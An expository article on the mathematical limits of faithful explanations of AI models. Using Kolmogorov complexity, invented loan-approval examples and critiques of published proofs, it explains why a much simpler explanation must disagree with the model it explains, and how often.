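# Why a much simpler explanation must disagree with the model it explains

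## What does it mean to explain a model faithfully?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the behaviour of trained systems understandable to people. Much of the work concerns systems too large for anyone to read, such as deep neural networks, and researchers have proposed many ways to describe such systems more simply after training. How accurate these simpler descriptions can be is partly a mathematical question, and answering it requires exact definitions of "model", "explanation", "accurate" and "simple".

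### A loan network and five rules

Take an invented case. A bank trains a neural network on its past loans. The network takes in forty facts about an applicant and returns "approve" or "refuse". Nobody at the bank can tell from the network's insides what it will return for a given person, so an analyst studies its outputs and writes five rules, which the reader works through from the top until one applies:

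1. If the applicant defaulted on a loan in the last two years, refuse.
2. If debt payments take more than 45% of income, refuse.
3. If income is above 60,000, approve.
4. If the applicant has held the same job for three years or more, approve.
5. Refuse everyone else.

A clerk can use this list to predict the network's output. Suppose an applicant has no defaults, spends 30% of income on debts, earns 40,000 and has been in the same job for four years. Rules 1 to 3 do not apply but rule 4 does, so the clerk predicts "approve". If the network returns "refuse" for the same applicant, perhaps because the applicant opened six credit cards last month (which none of the rules cover), the clerk's prediction is wrong and the applicant is a *disagreement* between the list and the network.

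The *model*, written f, is the function from inputs to outputs that the trained system computes. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines an AI system the same way. An *explanation*, written g, is a description from which a person or a computer can predict the model's outputs, so it is also a function on the same inputs. The rule list is a *post-hoc* explanation because the analyst wrote it for a network that already existed, and a *surrogate* because it is a small model that stands in for a large one. An explanation's *fidelity* is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the model. If the analyst runs both on 10,000 past applications and the outputs match on 9,400, fidelity on those applications is 94%. A *completely faithful* explanation agrees with the model on every possible input, including combinations of facts that no applicant has presented.

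The list is also a *global* explanation, since it covers every applicant. A letter telling one person "we refused you because debts take up half your income" is a *local* one. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes a local post-hoc method as a procedure that takes a function and a single input and returns information about the function's output for that input, such as a score for the importance of each fact or the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the decision. Many such outputs do not let anyone predict what happens to the next applicant, so they are explanations in a looser sense than the rule list.

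It is easy to make an explanation faithful, but hard to make it both faithful and simple. Günther and colleagues point out that a local explanation which just repeats the model's output ("refused, because the network returned 'refuse'") is perfectly faithful but gives the applicant no information. A copy of the whole network is also a faithful explanation, but it is far too long to read. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, note that the source code and weights of a downloadable language model completely describe its behaviour. A model with 7 billion weights, small by current standards, takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per weight. A person reading English day and night at average speed gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the file would take about fourteen years.

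### The function and the weights that encode it

A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are only one way of writing down the function it computes. Swapping two units in the same hidden layer (a row of units between input and output), along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weight file but leaves every output the same. A single layer of 100 units has 100 factorial possible orderings, roughly 10 to the power 158, all of which compute the same function. Suzuki and Wang make the more general point that each function corresponds to many programs.

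So a completely faithful explanation of f need not mention the weights. The size of the weight file doesn't determine how complicated f is, either. A network with a billion weights might return "refuse" for every input, and "it always refuses" would then explain it completely. Suzuki and Wang observe that one can redefine the output to include the values of the internal units, so the same framework also works for someone who cares about the network's internals as well as its decisions.

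Three papers have put the question into mathematical form. Rao (April 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and states as a "complexity gap theorem" that an explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on some input. Günther and colleagues (August 2025) study local explanations. They start from a set of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees of a certain depth, and ask how far an explanation narrows that set for someone who already knows the model's output. They call the explanation informative if the remaining functions form a less complex class, where complexity means how well the class can fit random labels. Suzuki and Wang (May 2026) also consider the task the system has to perform. They claim that a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur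 together.

Suzuki and Wang also give the most careful definition of complete faithfulness. Under their definition, a string of text is a completely faithful explanation if an interpretation program, fixed beforehand, can compute the model's outputs from that string and the input, to any desired precision. The program must be fixed beforehand because otherwise one could number all possible models and "explain" the bank's network as number 7, which would identify the network uniquely but not help the clerk. The definition also covers chatbots, whose answers vary from run to run, by having f return the probability of each possible answer.

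### Measuring disagreement

A smaller version of the loan example fits in a table. The network now takes three yes-or-no facts, so there are eight possible inputs. The explanation is a single rule: approve anyone without a recent default. The last column gives each kind of applicant's share of the bank's business. All the entries are invented.

| Recent default | Heavy debts | Long in job | Network | One-rule explanation | Share of applicants |
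|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | approve | approve | 30% |
| no | no | yes | approve | approve | 40% |
| no | yes | no | **refuse** | **approve** | 4% |
| no | yes | yes | approve | approve | 10% |
| yes | no | no | refuse | refuse | 6% |
| yes | no | yes | refuse | refuse | 5% |
| yes | yes | no | refuse | refuse | 4% |
| yes | yes | yes | **approve** | **refuse** | 1% |

Rao uses two measures of error, both based on a distance d between outputs. For yes-or-no decisions, the natural choice is d = 0 where the outputs match and d = 1 where they differ. The *expected error* is the average of d(f(x), g(x)) over a stated distribution of inputs x. If all eight inputs are equally likely, it is 2/8, or 25%. Under the bank's actual mix of applicants, it is 4% + 1% = 5%. With this distance, fidelity is one minus the expected error, so a fidelity figure is hard to interpret without its distribution.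 The same rule explaining the same network has a fidelity of 75% when all inputs are equally likely and 95% under the bank's mix.

The *worst-case error* is the largest value of d(f(x), g(x)) on any input, regardless of the input distribution. Here it is 1, and it would still be 1 if the two functions disagreed on only one input in a trillion. For yes-or-no outputs, worst-case error only shows whether the functions ever disagree. For numerical outputs, it also shows how large the disagreement can be. If the network returned a probability of repayment and the explanation was never off by more than 0.03, the worst-case error would be at most 0.03.

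Rao gives a short proof that expected error can never exceed worst-case error, so a guarantee about the worst case also covers the average. But low expected error doesn't guarantee low worst-case error. Suppose the two kinds of people on whom the network and the explanation disagree stop applying to the bank. Expected error drops to zero while worst-case error stays at 1. The explanation is still not completely faithful, because the network would treat such people differently from how the explanation says it would if they applied.

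### Measuring simplicity

If we write 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse" and read down the table, the network becomes the string 11010001 and the one-rule explanation becomes 11110000. Any yes-or-no model with finitely many possible inputs can be written as a string of bits this way, though the string is usually very long. Forty yes-or-no facts, for example, give about 1.1 trillion rows, with one bit for each. Asking how simple a function is is therefore close to asking how simple a string is, a question mathematicians answered in the 1960s.

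Compare two strings of eighteen bits:

010101010101010101

011001011010110101

The first is "01" repeated nine times. The second, which comes from *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012), has no obvious pattern and may have no description much shorter than itself. The contrast grows with length. A one-line program can print "01" a million times, and changing the count to a billion adds only about ten bits. A program that prints a record of two million coin tosses will almost certainly need about two million bits, which amounts to quoting the record.

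The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The program runs on a fixed *universal machine*, a computer that can carry out any computation given the right program. You can picture it as a programming language with unlimited time and memory. According to Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), three people arrived at the idea independently: Solomonoff in 1964 while working on induction, Kolmogorov in 1965 while working on information, and Chaitin in 1966 while working on randomness. Bédard also stresses that K is a property of an individual object. Shannon's entropy, the better-known measure of information, is defined for a probability distribution instead.

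The extension to functions is direct. K(f) is the length of the shortest program p such that the universal machine U, given p and an input x, returns f(x) for every x:

K(f) = min { length of p : U(p, x) = f(x) for all inputs x }

Rao uses this definition, and so does *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019), a work on an unrelated subject, so it wasn't invented to make explanations look difficult. For a function with a finite table, this complexity is nearly the same as that of the table written as a string. Adding a loop over the inputs turns a program for f into one that prints the table, and adding an instruction to look up the right row turns a program that prints the table into one for f. These additions take a fixed number of bits, plus a few to state how many inputs there are. A network's code and weight file together are one program for f, so their combined length is an upper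 bound on K(f), though the true value may be far lower.

K measures only the length of a program in bits, not how long the program takes to run or whether a person could follow it. Rao writes that K corresponds to the least mental effort needed to understand a function, but he gives no argument for this, and it is easy to doubt because a very short program can be baffling. Suzuki and Wang need only the weaker premise that an explanation must be short for people to understand it. They consider the objection that a long explanation might be readable if it is regular, like "01" repeated a million times, and reply that a regular text always has a short equivalent. Their premise is enough to show that if no short explanation is completely faithful, no understandable one is either.

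#### Changing the machine

The definition depends on the choice of universal machine, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. A LISP programmer can run any Python program by putting a Python interpreter, written in LISP, in front of it. The interpreter's length, s bits, is the same for every program, so the shortest LISP program for a function is at most s bits longer than the shortest Python one. Likewise, the shortest Python program is longer than the shortest LISP one by at most the length of a LISP interpreter written in Python. In general, for any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c, the same for every f, such that K measured on U and K measured on V differ by at most c.

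Rao writes in his commentary that the choice of machine matters only by "a constant factor", but his proof shows that the constant is added. His statement of the theorem also leaves out a condition. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes a machine that runs a program only if the programmer enters it twice in a row, and prints 0 otherwise. This machine is universal because it can compute anything an ordinary one can, but complexities on it are twice as large, a difference that no fixed constant can bound. The theorem holds for *optimal* universal machines, which can imitate any other machine by adding a fixed prefix to its programs. Rao assumes such a prefix in his proof without saying so. To meet this condition, K will refer to an optimal machine from here on.

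The theorem does not guarantee that c is small. If c were a million bits, it would far exceed any difference in complexity between 11010001 and 11110000, and for tables of that size K has no meaning independent of the machine. For a function whose shortest program is billions of bits long, a million bits would matter little. A machine could even have the bank's network built in, so that a single bit calls it up and K(f) is tiny. The theorem still holds for that machine, but c is huge. Comparing K(f) with K(g) therefore requires using the same machine for both, chosen without regard to the model being explained.

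#### Why nobody can compute K

No program can take any string and return its complexity, K. If there were one, somebody could write a second program that goes through all strings in order, calculates K for each, and prints the first whose complexity is at least a billion bits. It would consist of the K-calculator, a loop and the number one billion, which takes 30 bits to write. If the calculator and the loop come to a million bits, then a program of about a million bits prints a string that no program shorter than a billion bits can print, which is a contradiction. A longer calculator does not help, because one can always replace the billion with a larger number. Vitányi gives a full proof of the stronger result that no program can return K correctly on any infinite set of strings, even if it returns nothing for the rest.

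We can approach K from above by running every program up to a certain length for a thousand steps, recording the length of the shortest one that has printed the string, then repeating with a million steps, and so on. The recorded length never goes up, and it eventually reaches K. But some programs run forever, and no general test identifies them, so we can't always tell whether a shorter program will still print the string. Vitányi adds that no computable procedure approaches K from below. A programmer can show that a model is simpler than it looked by writing a shorter program for it, but there is no general method for showing that a model is as complex as it looks.

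## Why must a simpler explanation disagree with the model somewhere?

Suppose the shortest program that computes the bank's network is a million bits long, and an analyst offers an explanation that takes up 900,000 bits on the same machine. Even without testing, we know that the two must disagree on at least one applicant. If they agreed on every applicant, the explanation would itself be a program that computes the network, and it would be 100,000 bits shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible.

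Rao calls the general result the Complexity Gap Theorem. Let f be a model and g an explanation. If K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the universal machine, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

### The proof

Rao argues by contradiction:

1. Assume that K(g) < K(f) − c and that g(x) = f(x) for every input x.
2. A function is just an assignment of outputs to inputs, so f and g are one function under two names.
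3. By the definition of K, there is a program p of length K(g) such that U(p, x) = g(x) for every x.
4. Since g(x) = f(x), it is also true that U(p, x) = f(x) for every x. So p computes f.
5. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, so it can't exceed the length of p. Hence K(f) ≤ K(g).
6. This contradicts step 1, so f and g differ on at least one input.

The theorem is true even when the constant c is 0, because step 5 rules out K(g) < K(f) as well as K(g) < K(f) − c. Rao describes the theorem as a limit on explanations "significantly simpler" than the model, but his proof also covers an explanation that is simpler by a single bit.

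The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of K. Nearly the whole proof is step 2, which uses the fact that one function cannot have two different complexities. For the same reason, an explanation with K(g) *greater* than K(f) must also disagree with the model somewhere. Equal complexity does not guarantee agreement either. For example, an explanation that always predicts the opposite of the network's decision to approve or refuse is wrong about every applicant, yet it has almost the same complexity as the network because it only adds an instruction to swap the answers.

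K(g) may be much less than the length of the explanation as the analyst wrote it, so a long-winded explanation can still be completely faithful. The analyst can use the theorem without knowing K(g). If the explanation as written is a program shorter than K(f), then K(g) is also less than K(f), and the explanation must disagree with the model somewhere.

### When the constant matters

The proof holds only if the analyst measures the model and the explanation in the same language. Suppose a model sees only an applicant's postcode, and the analyst explains it with the sentence "Refuse applicants who live in Greater London." That sentence is 45 characters, or 315 bits at 7 bits per character. A program for the same function has to include a list of the London postcodes, so it might take 5,000 bits. The explanation agrees with the model on every applicant and looks far simpler only because the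 reader supplies the list.

To repair the comparison, one has to add the reader's contribution to the bill. Suzuki and Wang do this with the interpretation program in their definition of complete faithfulness. Let the explanation be a text of |e| characters, each taking at most L bits, and let c be the length of the interpretation program. Placing the interpretation program in front of the text gives a program for f on the original machine, so a completely faithful text must satisfy

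K(f) ≤ L × |e| + c.

The contrapositive is the theorem that the explanation disagrees with the model somewhere if L × |e| is less than K(f) − c. The constant c matters here, and it depends on the language of the explanation as well as on the machine.

Suzuki and Wang set L to 7 for plain English characters and 32 for the full international set. If a model has a K(f) of a billion bits and the interpretation program is ten million bits long, a completely faithful explanation in plain English characters needs at least 990 million ÷ 7, or about 141 million, characters. Reading it at their assumed speed of 238 words a minute would take about ninety days without a break.

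Multiplying by L prevents an analyst from making an explanation count as simpler just by changing its alphabet. An alphabet with one symbol for each pair of ordinary letters would halve the length of any explanation, but the reader would gain nothing. In *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) point out that squaring the number of symbols in a programming language halves every length, so a fair comparison multiplies each length by the logarithm of the number of symbols. Correcting for a change of interpreter requires addition instead of multiplication.

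In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968, translated from his 1965 Russian paper), Kolmogorov expected c to be small. In a passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, he supposed that reasonable choices of machine would give estimates that differ by hundreds of bits, rather than tens of thousands. The complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would then be, for practical purposes, a definite number.

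That is plausible for programming languages, but much less so for English. A program that can act on any English explanation needs to know roughly what an educated reader knows, including where London is. The closest thing we have is a language model, and the 7-billion-weight model from the last section takes up 56 billion bits. A much shorter program might do the same job, but nobody has found one. If c were 56 billion bits, the inequality would not guarantee disagreement for any model with K(f) below that figure. Suzuki and Wang fix the interpretation program in advance and treat its length as a constant, which is mathematically correct but leaves open how complex a model must be before the guarantee applies. For explanations in a small formal language, such as decision trees or rule lists, the interpreter is short, so this problem mostly disappears.

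The literature uses two versions of K, and switching between them requires a much smaller correction. In the *plain* version, any string can be a program. In the *prefix-free* version, no valid program is the beginning of another, so the machine can detect where each program ends. Suzuki and Wang show that the prefix-free complexity of a string exceeds its plain complexity C by at most 2 log(C + 1) plus a constant. When C is a billion bits, the logarithmic term is about 60 bits. Using the same version for the model and the explanation makes this correction unnecessary.

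### An exact explanation needs exactly K(f) bits

Rao proves in a companion theorem that the least complex explanation with zero error has a complexity of exactly K(f). For worst-case error, the proof is short. The model f itself has zero error and a program of K(f) bits, so the minimum is at most K(f). Any explanation with zero worst-case error agrees with f on every input, so it is the same function and has the same complexity, which means the minimum can't be lower than K(f).

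Rao's argument is longer and uses a lemma that if k is less than K(f), the smallest error that explanations of at most k bits can achieve is above zero. The lemma is correct for worst-case error, though his proof skips a step. The missing step is that only finitely many programs have at most k bits, so one of the resulting explanations has the smallest error, and the errors can't keep shrinking towards zero without reaching it. Since none of these explanations equals f, the smallest error is not zero.

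He also claims the lemma for expected error, but it fails there. Suppose a bank's model has forty yes-or-no inputs, one of which records whether the applicant is a company. The model approves every individual, but its answers for companies are as patternless as coin tosses. A company can have about 550 billion combinations of inputs, so K(f) is almost certainly around 550 billion bits. If the bank receives applications only from individuals, the explanation "it always approves" has an expected error of zero and takes perhaps a hundred bits.

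The mistake is in how Rao's proof handles inputs of zero probability. He constructs a second model that matches f on inputs that occur and is simple elsewhere, and shows that this model is less complex than f. He treats this as a contradiction because one could recover f by adding corrections to the second model, and so describe f in fewer than K(f) bits. But the corrections also take up bits, about 550 billion in the example. So the companion theorem holds for worst-case error, and for expected error if every possible input has some chance of occurring, but not for expected error in general.

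### Most functions have no short description

Applying the theorem to a particular model requires knowing that K(f) is large, which no general method can establish. A counting argument avoids this problem by considering all functions at once.

There are 2 programs of one bit, 4 of two bits, 8 of three bits and so on. Including the empty program, the number with at most k bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1.

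Each program computes at most one function, so at most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions have a description of k bits or fewer. Rao proves this as a lemma. The true number is smaller because many programs compute the same function as another program or compute nothing useful.

A table for a function of n yes-or-no inputs has 2^n rows, so there are 2^(2^n) possible functions. Kolmogorov starts his paper from the same kind of count, defining the entropy of a variable that can take any of N values as log₂ N bits. For these tables log₂ N is 2^n, or one bit per row. Few functions have descriptions much shorter than that. For any n, fewer than one function in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than its table, and fewer than one in 500,000 has a description at least twenty bits shorter.

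A page of 3,000 plain English characters contains 21,000 bits, so there are about 2^21,000 possible pages, nearly all of them gibberish. Fifteen yes-or-no facts can be combined in 32,768 ways, which gives 2^32,768 possible yes-or-no functions. There are far more functions than pages, so almost none of these functions has a completely faithful one-page explanation.

This version doesn't need the constant c. Once the interpretation program is fixed, each page describes at most one function, however much knowledge the program contains. A more sophisticated program can change which functions have one-page explanations, but it can't increase the number of possible pages. The argument shows only that a function picked at random almost certainly has no one-page explanation. Training doesn't pick functions at random, so the argument doesn't settle whether trained networks are complex enough for the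 limit to matter.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only to explanations that predict an output for every input, so it does not cover a list of importance scores on its own. If the analyst adds a procedure for turning the scores into predictions, the theorem applies to the scores and the procedure together.

The model must also have a program. Suzuki and Wang point out that there are uncountably many functions but only countably many finite texts, so most functions have no finite description. They restrict their theory to functions that a computer can compute, which still covers AI systems because they run on computers.

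The model and its explanation need to return the same kind of output, and the choice of output can change whether a simpler explanation must disagree with the model. Suppose the network returns a probability of repayment to ten decimal places and the bank approves anyone above 0.8. An explanation of the decisions only has to match the function that returns "approve" or "refuse". That function may be far simpler than the one that returns the probabilities, and it is at most a few bits more complex, since those bits are enough to state the cut-off.

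The explanation has to agree with the network on all inputs, including those that never occur. Relaxing this requirement can make a short exact explanation possible. If the analyst only wants to match the network on the bank's 10,000 past applications, each with forty yes-or-no facts, a lookup table can do so in 10,000 × 41 = 410,000 bits plus a short search routine, however complex the network is. The theorem still holds on this smaller set of inputs, but K(f) must then mean the length of the shortest program that gets those 10,000 cases right.

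Finally, the theorem compares the explanation's length with K(f), the length of the shortest exact description of the model, not with the number of parameters. Rao writes that no representation simpler than "the model itself" can explain it perfectly, and that phrase is easy to misread as meaning the network file. A billion-weight network that refuses everyone has a three-word exact explanation. This is consistent with the theorem because K(f) is tiny.

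Even when all these conditions hold, the proof does not show where the disagreement is. Running the model and the explanation on every input in turn will eventually find it. This could take 1.1 trillion comparisons if each input consists of forty yes-or-no facts, and for a chatbot, whose possible inputs have no maximum length, the proof sets no limit on how long it could take. The proof also does not show how large or how common the disagreement is. If the outputs are numbers, they might differ only in the tenth decimal place, and the explanation might fail on a single input or on half of them.

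## On how many inputs must they disagree?

An explanation that is much simpler than the model can't disagree with it on only a handful of inputs. Suppose the analyst's rule list were wrong about just five applicants. Adding those five to the list as exceptions would make it describe the network exactly. Five exceptions take up very few bits, so the original list can't have been much simpler than the network. The same reasoning gives a minimum number of disagreements for any complexity gap.

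### Patching the explanation

Let f be a yes-or-no model with n yes-or-no inputs, so that there are N = 2^n possible inputs, and let g be an explanation that disagrees with f on m of them. One way to describe f exactly is to write down:

1. the shortest program for g, which takes K(g) bits;
2. a list of the m inputs on which g is wrong;
3. a fixed instruction to compute g and swap the answer if the input is on the list.

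Writing out the list in full takes n bits per input. It is cheaper to number all the possible lists of m inputs and state only the number. There are C(N, m) such lists, where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of N, so the number takes up log₂ C(N, m) bits. The shortest program for f can't be longer than this description, which means that

K(f) − K(g) ≤ log₂ C(N, m) + overhead.

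The overhead covers the fixed instruction and the values of n and m, and is at most a constant plus a small multiple of n. This *patching bound* has an elementary derivation, which is not in Rao's paper. Vereshchagin and Vitányi give a much more general version in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, which studies how few bits can describe a string when some error is allowed. They point out that one can describe any string by describing a set that contains it and then giving its position in the set. Here the string is the model's truth table, and the set contains every table that differs from the explanation's in m rows.

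If n = 20, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. With a gap of 100,000 bits, the inequality holds only if m is at least about 12,800, so the explanation must be wrong on at least 1.2% of inputs. Listing the exceptions at 20 bits each would guarantee only 5,000 errors. The table gives the minimum for other gaps. It ignores the overhead, which would lower the first row noticeably and the others very little.

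| Complexity gap (bits) | Minimum number of disagreements | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 65 | 0.006% |
| 10,000 | 850 | 0.08% |
| 100,000 | 12,800 | 1.2% |
| 500,000 | 107,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 392,000 | 37% |

A gap of 100,000 bits also rules out disagreement on more than 98.8% of inputs, because swapping all the answers of an explanation that is wrong almost everywhere would make it nearly right.

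The guarantee looks much weaker for models with large inputs. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels takes up 784 bits, and there are about 10^236 such images. Suppose a yes-or-no image classifier is 56 billion bits more complex than its explanation, which is the size of the weight file of the 7-billion-weight model from the first section. Each exception takes at most 784 bits to list, so the two must disagree on at least 71 million images, a negligible share of the total. For inputs of this size, the patching bound can't rule out an explanation with 99.999% fidelity on images drawn uniformly at random.

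### One error or half the inputs

The patching bound gives a minimum, and the true number of disagreements can be far higher. That number can differ widely between two models with the same complexity gap. In one example, both models take 1,000 yes-or-no facts as input and are about 1,000 bits more complex than a constant function, which always returns the same answer.

The *single-exception* model returns 1 for one input, a pass code of 1,000 random bits, and 0 for every other input. An exact description of the model has to include the pass code, and almost no pass code can be described in far fewer than 1,000 bits. Yet the explanation "it always returns 0" is wrong on only one of the 2^1000 inputs. Since listing one exception takes about 1,000 bits, one disagreement is exactly the minimum that the patching bound allows.

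This example also shows a problem with Rao's Theorem 2.18, which Rao calls the error-complexity trade-off. According to the theorem, any explanation with fewer than K(f) − c bits has an error of at least the smallest possible distance between a correct output and an incorrect one. For yes-or-no outputs, that distance is 1. A worst-case error of 1 only means that the explanation is wrong on at least one input, which the Complexity Gap Theorem already established. An expected error of 1 would mean that it is wrong on every input, but "it always returns 0" is wrong on only one. Rao's proof uses worst-case error, but his statement of the theorem doesn't restrict it to that measure. If the outputs are real numbers, an incorrect output can be as close to the correct one as you like, so the theorem's lower bound on the error is zero, which gives no information.

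The *hidden-parity* model, which behaves very differently, returns 1 if an odd number of the facts in a secret subset S are "yes", and 0 otherwise. A coin toss for each of the 1,000 facts decides whether it belongs to S. For example, with four facts and S = {1, 3, 4}, the input 1011 has three "yes" answers within S, so the model returns 1. Changing any fact in S reverses the output, whatever the other facts are. Stating S takes 1,000 bits, and again almost no subset has a much shorter description.

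For nearly every S, an explanation of at most 950 bits does hardly better than a coin toss. The proof is another elementary one that is not in Rao's paper. It combines a count of short explanations with a standard fact about parity functions. We write the outputs as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, and define the *correlation* between two functions as the average of the product of their outputs over all inputs. This equals the share of inputs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree, so an explanation with an error of 50% has a correlation of zero with the model.

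1. Any two different parity functions have a correlation of zero. Some fact belongs to one subset and not to the other. Pair up the inputs that differ only in that fact. Within each pair, one parity changes and the other stays the same, so they agree on exactly one of the two inputs.
2. There are 2^1000 parity functions, one for each subset, and a function's table also has 2^1000 entries. The parities therefore act as a complete set of perpendicular axes, a fact that *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) proves in general. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of an explanation's correlations with all the parities add up to the average of its squared output, which is 1. This is *Parseval's identity*, and *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives it in the same form.
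3. It follows that one explanation can have a correlation of 0.02 or more with at most 1/0.02² = 2,500 parities. A correlation of 0.02 corresponds to an error of 49%.
4. There are fewer than 2^951 explanations of 950 bits or less. Between them they can achieve an error of 49% or less on at most 2,500 × 2^951 parities. That is fewer than one in 200 billion of the 2^1000 parities.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares parities to the sine and cosine waves that engineers break a signal into. A short explanation can match a few parities, but almost certainly not one chosen at random.

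For the hidden-parity model, the smallest possible error stays near 50% until the explanation is long enough to specify S, at around 1,000 bits plus a constant, and then falls to zero. We can't infer from the complexity gap alone how often a short explanation will be wrong, because one with a gap of about 1,000 bits may fail on one input in 2^1000 or on half of them.

### Random functions

For a function picked at random from all the yes-or-no functions of n facts, the patching bound turns out to be almost exact. By the counting argument of the last section, fewer than one such function in 2^n has a K(f) below N − n, so K(f) is nearly always close to N, one bit per row of the truth table. Suppose an explanation is wrong on a share δ of the inputs, with δ no more than a half. The number of ways to choose those inputs is at most 2^(N·H(δ)), where

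H(δ) = δ log₂(1/δ) + (1 − δ) log₂(1/(1 − δ))

is the *binary entropy*, which rises from 0 at δ = 0 to 1 at δ = 1/2. Substituting this into the patching bound gives

K(g) ≥ N × (1 − H(δ)),

less a small multiple of n. At δ = 25% the entropy is 0.811, so an explanation that is wrong on no more than a quarter of the inputs needs at least about 0.19 × 2^n bits.

In Theorem 2.21, Rao makes the much stronger claim that, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n), a random function disagrees with every explanation of up to about 2^n − n bits on at least 25% of inputs. A simple counterexample is an explanation that stores the first 60% of the truth table and, for every other input, returns whichever of 0 or 1 is more common in the remaining 40%. It is wrong on at most half of that 40%, or 20% of all inputs. It takes up 0.6 × 2^n bits plus a small constant, which is well within Rao's limit once n is reasonably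 large. The same construction works for every yes-or-no function.

The mistake is in the last step of Rao's proof. He correctly calculates that any one explanation, fixed in advance, matches a random function on at least three quarters of inputs with probability at most e^(−N/8), or about 2^(−0.18N). He then multiplies this by the number of explanations, which is about 2^N when the limit on their length is close to N bits. The product is about 2^(0.82N), which is useless as an upper limit on a probability because it is greater than 1. Rao argues that the shrinking factor dominates for large n, but both exponents are proportional to N, and the growing factor's exponent is more than five times as large. His argument does work for explanations of up to about 0.18N bits, just short of the true threshold of 0.19N.

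Proving that 0.19N is the threshold also requires showing that explanations of that length exist. Store-and-guess needs half the table to guarantee an error of 25%. For a random function, a shorter method is to split the table into blocks of three rows and store only the majority value of each block. Two of the eight possible blocks, 000 and 111, then have no errors and the other six have one each, which averages 0.75 errors per three rows, or 25%. This takes only a third of the table, and longer blocks do better still. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that there is a collection of about 2^(N(1 − H(δ))) tables, times a power of N, such that every possible table differs from at least one member in at most a share δ of its rows. A short program can find such a collection by brute force, so the explanation only has to state which member to use. Its length is N(1 − H(δ)) bits plus a small multiple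 of n, which matches the lower limit.

This trade-off is a case of *rate-distortion theory*, which Claude Shannon founded to work out how many bits one needs to send a message if the receiver can tolerate some errors. For a random function it looks like this:

| Permitted error | Shortest explanation, as a share of the truth table | Store-and-guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 98% |
| 10% | 53% | 80% |
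| 20% | 28% | 60% |
| 25% | 19% | 50% |
| 40% | 3% | 20% |

Rao's broader conclusion, that random functions have no good short explanations, still holds with the corrected numbers. The page of 3,000 plain English characters from the last section holds 21,000 bits. A random function of twenty facts has a table of 1,048,576 bits, so a page can hold only 2% of it. For almost all such functions, no page of text gives the correct output on more than about 58% of inputs, while a one-word explanation that names the more common answer is right on at least 50%.

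### Smooth functions

Many models return numbers instead of yes or no, and similar inputs often get similar outputs. A function is *L-Lipschitz* if the difference between its outputs for two inputs is never more than L times the distance between the inputs. If L is 1 and two applicants are 0.01 apart, their scores differ by at most 0.01. This kind of smoothness makes short explanations possible when the inputs have few dimensions, as Rao's Theorem 3.2 shows. Suppose the inputs are points in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and δ is the permitted worst-case error. The explanation divides the cube into a grid of small cells and stores the model's output, suitably rounded, at the centre of each. If the cells are small enough, the stored value is within δ of the model's output everywhere in the cell. For a fixed d, and outputs in a fixed range, this takes on the order of (L/δ)^d ×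 log(L/δ) bits.

Rao takes the result to show that the complexity of explanations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But an upper limit can't show that anything grows. A constant function is L-Lipschitz too, and "it always returns 0.5" is a complete explanation of one however many inputs there are. What one can prove is that some smooth functions are this hard to explain, by the following construction:

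1. Divide the cube into cells of side 6δ/L. The number of cells along each edge is L/(6δ), rounded down. Call the total number of cells M, which is that number to the power d.
2. At the centre of each cell, place a cone-shaped bump of height 3δ that slopes down at rate L, so that it reaches zero at the cell's walls.
3. Each bump can be present or absent, which gives 2^M different functions. All of them are L-Lipschitz because nothing in them slopes more steeply than L.
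4. Any two of these functions differ by 3δ at the centre of some bump. If one explanation were within δ of both, they would be within 2δ of each other, so each explanation can serve at most one function.
5. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) explanations of k bits or less. To serve all 2^M functions, k must be at least M.

So at least one of the functions needs M bits, where M is on the order of (L/δ)^d for a fixed d. More than 99.9% of them need at least M − 10 bits. With L = 1 and an error of at most 0.01, M is 256 for two inputs and 1.1 trillion for ten. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) uses the same bumps to prove the result in a more general setting, where the inputs may themselves be functions.

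The count of bumps is a lower limit on the *metric entropy* of a class of functions, which is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest number of functions needed for every member of the class to be within a given error of one of them. The classic work on it is *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces* (Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov, 1959). *Entropies of Several Sets of Real Valued Functions* (Clements, 1963) reports one of its theorems, which is that for functions of d inputs with bounded outputs and smoothness q, the entropy is on the order of (1/δ)^(d/q), where δ is the permitted error. A Lipschitz function has q = 1, and a function whose fourth derivatives all exist and are themselves Lipschitz has q = 5. With ten inputs and a permitted error of 0.01, raising q from 1 to 5 lowers the exponent from 10 to 2 and the required number of bits from about 10^20 to about 10,000, ignoring constants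 that can be large.

Clements proves that average error, with all inputs in the cube equally likely, leads to the same order of growth as worst-case error. Two functions that differ in only one bump are far apart at its centre but nearly identical on average, so his proof selects a large subset of the bump patterns in which any two differ in a substantial share of the bumps. Tolerating a few large errors in exchange for a good average therefore doesn't make short explanations possible for smooth functions with many inputs, at least not for the class as a whole.

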